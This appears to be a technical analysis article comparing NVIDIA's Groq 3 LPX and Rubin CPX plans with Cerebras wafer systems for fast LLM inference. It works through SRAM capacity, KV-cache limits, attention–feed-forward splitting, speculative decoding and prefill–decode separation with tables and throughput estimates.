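NVIDIA may have restarted the Rubin CPX project. 李, in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, and Schilling, in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7*, both report the restart. 李 cites the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, who found that production is planned for the first quarter of 2027. The new version would have 168 GB of HBM, compared with 288 GB on a standard Rubin GPU, and nearly the same arithmetic speed, making it much less specialised than the original CPX. Kuo expects NVIDIA to recommend one CPX for each Rubin GPU and to send the cache between them by RDMA over Ethernet. Cerebras's wafers already receive caches over that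 kind of network, so a CPX could presumably supply them too, though the two companies' roadmap doesn't mention it.

The Groq system, called Groq 3 LPX, is a rack of 256 small chips that keep data in SRAM. It entered full production in August 2026, according to NVIDIA, and StorageReview reports that Nebius is the first AI cloud to put it into service. One rack has almost as much SRAM as a CS-4 with its three wafers:

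| | Groq 3 LPX rack | CS-4 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 chips | 3 wafers |
| SRAM | 128 GB | 132 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 40 PB/s | 130 PB/s |
| 8-bit arithmetic | about 307 petaflops | about 94 petaflops |

The Groq memory figures come from NVIDIA. The arithmetic figure is 256 times the 1.2 petaflops per chip that *Nvidia Inference* (jianyuh, 2026) gives. The CS-4 figures are three times those of one WSE-3 Turbo.

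The two designs also divide a model differently. Cerebras puts whole layers on each wafer, while the Groq system spreads each layer over many chips that work in parallel. Groq's compiler schedules every transfer between chips to the clock cycle before the program starts, so the chips don't lose time working out which one can use a link. NVIDIA argues that large chips only postpone the networking problem until a model no longer fits on one. The argument has some merit, since Kimi K3 needs 59 wafers and spends roughly a seventh to a quarter of its time per token on transfers between them. But the trillion-parameter model doesn't fit on one Groq rack either, and would need four for its weights alone.

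### Separating attention from the feed-forward layers

Both designs have so little SRAM that they run short of space for KV caches. NVIDIA addresses this with attention–feed-forward disaggregation, in which GPUs store the caches and compute attention while the SRAM chips run the rest of each layer, the feed-forward network. This network includes the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

Lockwood attributes the method to the Chinese developer StepFun and considers it practical only for mixture-of-experts models. These already send data between chips to reach the chosen experts, so the extra traffic adds less overhead.

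With this method, the SRAM chips still have to hold nearly the full model, because feed-forward layers make up 97.7% of DeepSeek R1's parameters and 98.9% of Kimi K2's, according to Cryptonomist (2026). It does remove the limit on caches, since an operator who needs more room for them can add GPUs without adding SRAM.

The drawback is that each token requires a round trip for every layer that uses full attention. Cryptonomist counts 40 round trips per token for a model with 40 layers. With prefill–decode splitting, the GPUs send the cache once per call, however long the answer is.

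The table shows how the trade-off changes with speed for Kimi K3. It uses the earlier estimate of 48 one-way trips per token at 3 microseconds each. NVIDIA promises "near zero" latency for its own link but gives no number. Each request has 400,000 tokens of context, so its cache is 5.5 GB. The last column is the number of users whose caches one Vera Rubin rack could read quickly enough at its peak bandwidth of 1.6 petabytes per second.

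| Speed per user | Time per token | Share spent on trips | Users per GPU rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens/s | 2.5 ms | 6% | about 720 |
| 1,000 tokens/s | 1 ms | 14% | about 290 |
| 2,000 tokens/s | 0.5 ms | 29% | about 145 |

The 59 wafers have room for about 120 such requests at any speed. At 400 tokens per second, the GPU rack supports six times as many users, although it also needs about 12 Groq racks to hold the experts. At 2,000 tokens per second, it supports only a fifth more users than the wafers, and that assumes peak bandwidth, which real GPUs don't reach. The GPUs have enough memory for thousands of these caches but can't read them fast enough.

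### Drafting with a small model

The other alternative is speculative decoding, in which a large model checks several of a small model's guesses in one pass. If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, and the small model drafts n tokens, the average number of tokens gained per pass is:

(1 − aⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

This assumes that each drafted token has the same chance of being accepted, independently of the others. With four drafted tokens and an 80% acceptance rate, each pass yields about 3.4 tokens.

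In NVIDIA's version, Groq chips run the small model and GPUs run the large one. Each machine keeps its own cache, and little more than the drafted tokens crosses the network. Suppose a GPU pass takes 10 milliseconds and the Groq chips draft 3,400 tokens per second. Drafting four tokens takes 1.2 milliseconds, so the user gets about 300 tokens per second instead of 100. Even instant drafting would raise that to only about 340, because the GPU pass takes most of the time.

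This makes drafting a cheap way to speed up a GPU service, but not a way to reach thousands of tokens per second with a large model. It can also be combined with the other methods. For example, an operator could send prompts to GPUs and use a small model to speed up decode on the wafers.

### Is prefill–decode best for very fast answers?

Talpade writes that separating prefill from decode is "uniquely advantageous" for highly interactive inference. An accompanying chart ranks four methods by generation speed, from slowest to fastest: ordinary GPU serving, drafting, attention–feed-forward splitting and prefill–decode separation. The chart has no numbers, and only the prefill–decode entry specifies Cerebras decode, so most of that entry's advantage could come from the wafer rather than from separating the stages. Separating the stages on GPUs made Cloudflare's answers faster, but they remained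 far below wafer speeds.

The reasoning behind the ranking is still sound. At 2,000 tokens per second, a token has half a millisecond to pass through the entire model, and repeated trips to a GPU use up much of that time. Keeping all of decode in SRAM avoids those trips. Passing data between wafers still adds delay, but a service that splits attention from the experts would have that delay too if its experts filled several wafers or racks.

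The best evidence for Cerebras's argument comes from NVIDIA. It reports that Artificial Analysis tested the Groq system on Gemma 4 31B, a dense model, and measured 3,382 tokens per second with 10,000 tokens of context and 3,431 with 100,000. The Groq chips computed attention themselves and kept the cache in SRAM, as Cerebras's wafers do. The result supports keeping all of decode in SRAM, but it doesn't show that this requires wafers. NVIDIA also offers the Groq system for ordinary prefill–decode splitting, with Vera Rubin GPUs processing the prompts.

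A 31-billion-parameter model fits in one Groq rack, so the test doesn't cover the problem that attention–feed-forward splitting is meant to solve. For trillion-parameter models with 400,000 tokens of context, NVIDIA claims up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of its older GB200 NVL72 rack at 400 tokens per second per user. The ratio is so large partly because GPUs alone perform poorly at that speed, which is still well below the 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second that Cerebras sells.

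The two companies' arguments therefore mostly apply to different customers. For very long contexts at a few hundred tokens per second, NVIDIA's method looks better because it can hold many more caches. Above about 1,000 tokens per second, Cerebras's method is more convincing as long as the caches fit. NVIDIA could test where one method overtakes the other by running the same large model with both on its Groq system, which would keep the decode hardware the same.
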